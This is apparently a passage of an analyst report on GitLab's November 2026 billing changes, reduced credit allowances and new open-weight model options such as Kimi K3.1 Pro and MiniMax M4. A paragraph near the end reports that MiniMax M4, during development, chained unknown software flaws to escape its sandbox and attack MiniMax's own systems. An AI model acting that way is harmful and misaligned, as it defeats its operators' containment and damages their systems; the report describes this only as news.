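### Fewer billed requests from 19 November

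With version 19.6 on 19 November, GitLab (2026) announced that most customers' credits would "go up to twice as far" because it had reduced the number of requests it bills for each task. The number of calls per credit stayed the same for every model. GitLab says the savings also apply to the open-weight models it offers, so if the reduction is the same for every model, the ratios above don't change.

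"Up to twice" is a maximum, and GitLab promises no minimum. As evidence, GitLab cites a real team of 500 people whose October work would have led to fewer billed requests in every type of use. GitLab chose the example, so it is weak evidence of what other teams would save. GitLab expects the largest savings in Duo Developer, the agent that turns a written request into a merge request, because its sessions are long and involve a lot of text.

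GitLab adds that "eligible tasks use even fewer requests" with prompt caching, although caching only makes a call cheaper for the host and doesn't remove it. The most likely explanation is that GitLab changed which calls it counts, and passes on part of what it saves from caching. It may also have changed its agents to do more in each call. Either way, the DeepSWE costs above assume that GitLab bills every step, so they could be up to twice what a customer on the new terms would pay.

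A bank might turn caching off so that Fireworks doesn't hold its text in memory, even for a few minutes. Before the change, this only made responses slower. Under the new terms, the bank also loses part of the savings, and GitLab hasn't published how much.

Flat-rate features, such as code review at 25 cents, cost the same as before. Self-hosted models stay at eight requests per credit, and GitLab says the savings apply to models "offered through GitLab", which suggests that customers who run their own models get none of them. That would considerably weaken the case for self-hosting. If the billed requests for hosted GLM 5.3 fall by half, work that used to cost 20 cents will cost 10, less than the 12.5-cent fee for running the model on one's own machines. For K3, renting two machines would break even at about 203,000 calls a month, up from about 72,000, measured in calls under the old terms.

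### Opting in, opting out and the smaller allowance

New customers have been on the new terms since 19 November. Existing customers can opt in at any time but can't go back. GitLab will move the rest to the new terms on 18 December unless they opt out before then. A customer that opts out keeps its current terms and included credits until its next renewal or for 12 months, whichever comes first.

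GitLab is cutting the included credits by a third. From 1 January 2027, each Premium user will get $8 a month instead of $12, and each Ultimate user $16 instead of $24. GitLab presents this as a separate change, but both changes affect how much work the credits cover. A user's allowance will cover as much work as before only if the billed requests for that work fall by at least a third, or in GitLab's terms, if each credit goes at least 1.5 times as far.

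For example, $12 buys 38.4 calls to Sonnet 5.5. If an average question to the chat takes three calls, that is 12.8 questions a month. From January, $8 will buy 25.6 calls, which is again 12.8 questions if each one takes two billed calls instead of three. For other reductions, the January allowance compares with the old one as follows:

| Fall in billed requests | How far each credit goes | Work covered by the January allowance |
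|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 times | 67% |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 83% |
| One third | 1.5 times | 100% |
| Half | 2.0 times | 133% |

Changes to the default model have affected the allowance even more. Early in 2026, when the chat ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, $12 bought a Premium user about 80 calls. With Sonnet 4.6, it bought 24 calls. Users who want many short answers can still pick Haiku 5.5 or M3, which will give 64 calls for $8.

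The January cut affects only work that GitLab bills to a person, mainly chat. When a flow runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to the software instead of a user, GitLab bills the customer's whole account, even if a developer started the flow. These flows include GitLab's own and those that customers build. They can't use anyone's included credits, so the cut doesn't affect them, and customers still benefit from fewer billed requests.

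The five developers from the April example together run 14 pipeline repairs of six calls each and 72 code reviews a month, and they use the chat a little. With Sonnet 5.5 and the November billing rules, the repairs cost $26.25 and the reviews $18, so the bill is about $44 before any discount on their pool of credits. Their April bill was $38 because their included credits then covered some of the flows. If the new terms halve the requests, the repairs cost about $13 and the bill falls to $31. The chat fits within the smaller allowance if they use Haiku 5.5 for it, so this team should accept the new terms.

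A team that mainly uses the chat and rarely exceeds its included credits could do better by opting out, if its requests fall by less than a third. Customers should ask their GitLab account team before 18 December to compare their recent usage under the old and new terms. A customer that opts in early gets a few weeks of fewer requests with the full $12 or $24 allowance, but gives up the option of keeping that allowance next year.

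GitLab also suggests spending the saved credits on new work, such as scheduled automations, which run a flow at set times. One of its examples is an hourly check of a team's pipeline health. The price per call matters far more for such frequent checks than for an occasional repair. At six billed calls per run, the 720 runs in a 30-day month would cost $1,350 with Sonnet 5.5 and $540 with M3 or Haiku 5.5.

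### How much customers use the platform

GitLab's customers are spending much more on usage, though it is unclear how much of this goes to the open-weight models. MarketBeat's *What GitLab (GTLB) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* puts the annual rate of paid consumption at more than $160 million at the end of October, up from $42 million three months earlier. GitLab had aimed for $100 million by the end of its financial year, as AskTraders' *GitLab Shares Jump 12.9% After Raised Outlook* also reports.

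Agents probably account for less than half of the $160 million. According to MarketBeat, the Duo Agent Platform's paid rate grew by more than 80% over the quarter. Even if the platform had made up all of the $42 million in July, 80% growth would bring it to only about $76 million. This estimate assumes that GitLab defines the two rates in the same way and that growth wasn't far above 80%. Much of the rest may come from GitLab Flex, an annual commitment that customers can divide between user seats and credits for various products. More than 1,800 customers had committed over $135 million to it.

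None of these figures is broken down by model. GitLab's customers can see their own credit use by model, type of flow and project in a dashboard introduced with version 19.5.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3.1 Flash

That dashboard is also the easiest way to find the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. GitLab's customers could select it for the chat and most other agents by mid-November, but the price list of 24 November has no rate for it. The same is true of Claude Fable 5.2 and two of the Gemini 4 models, so GitLab seems to add models to the menu faster than to the price list. K3's rate of 1.82 calls per credit may not apply to K3.1 Pro, but an administrator can run a few tasks on the new model and see how many credits they use.

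K3.1 Pro was GitLab's only new hosted open-weight model for agents between September and mid-November. Over the same period, the number of closed models that customers could choose for general agent work rose from 29 to 40. GitLab doesn't mention any new hosted models in its highlights for version 19.6.

MiniMax M3.1 Flash would have been easy to add, because it has the same size and context window as M3 and should need similar hardware. MiniMax launched the service on 19 October and released the weights on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

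The improvements make M3.1 Flash more efficient to run. MiniMax used quantization-aware training, which rounds the model's numbers to a shorter format during training so that it loses less accuracy when a host compresses it. The model also supports speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens, the full model checks them together, and the host keeps those that pass. This is faster than producing tokens one at a time. Both techniques lower the host's costs, but GitLab's customers would save money only if GitLab lowered its rate.

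### MiniMax M4

MiniMax followed with a much larger model, M4, on 3 December. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, nearly as many as K3, but uses 66 billion for each token, compared with K3's 104 billion. MiniMax ranks M4 among the best Chinese and open-source models for most tasks the company tested. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company admits M4 lags well behind the best models from outside China.

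M4's main technical advance is in how it stores the keys and values that a model keeps for every token of a conversation. M3 keeps all of them in the processor's fast memory, which is scarce in China. M4 needs a quarter as much storage per token, and MiniMax moves most of this data to ordinary solid-state drives. Drives are much slower than memory, so the model predicts which blocks of data the next layer will need, and the system fetches them while the current layer is still computing.

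This suits coding agents, because they resend the same long conversation with every call. MiniMax charges 5 cents per million tokens of cached input for M4, a sixth of Moonshot's price for K3. New input costs 80 cents per million tokens and output costs $3.10. A typical agent call has 48,000 tokens of input, 90% of it cached, and 500 tokens of output. It would cost about three quarters of a cent with M4, compared with half a cent with M3 and 2 cents with GLM 5.3. If GitLab marked up M4 as much as the three models it added in September, the call would cost roughly 8 to 20 cents.

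GitLab can't yet host M4 through Fireworks, as it does M3, because MiniMax hasn't released the weights. MiniMax hopes to release them within a few weeks, after safety reviews, and Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* also reports the plan. The cost for an American host to run M4 is uncertain. MiniMax advertises three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1, but its M4 figure comes from a Huawei processor and its Kimi figure from an Nvidia one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. A customer couldn't run M4 on a single machine with eight H200s, because even at four bits per parameter the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and the machine has 1.1 terabytes of memory.

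An incident during M4's development prompted the safety reviews. According to Mediasat, the model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software, combined them to escape its sandbox and attacked MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax then weakened some of the public version's hacking abilities and reserved a stronger edition for approved security researchers. GitLab's flows also run the agent in a sandbox, so GitLab would have to test how well that sandbox contains M4 before adding the model to the menu.

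Z.ai also has a newer model, GLM-5.4, with an output price about 5% lower than GLM 5.3's, according to a comparison in Mediasat. All three models that GitLab added in September therefore had successors within three months, but the only successor GitLab offered by mid-November was Moonshot's.
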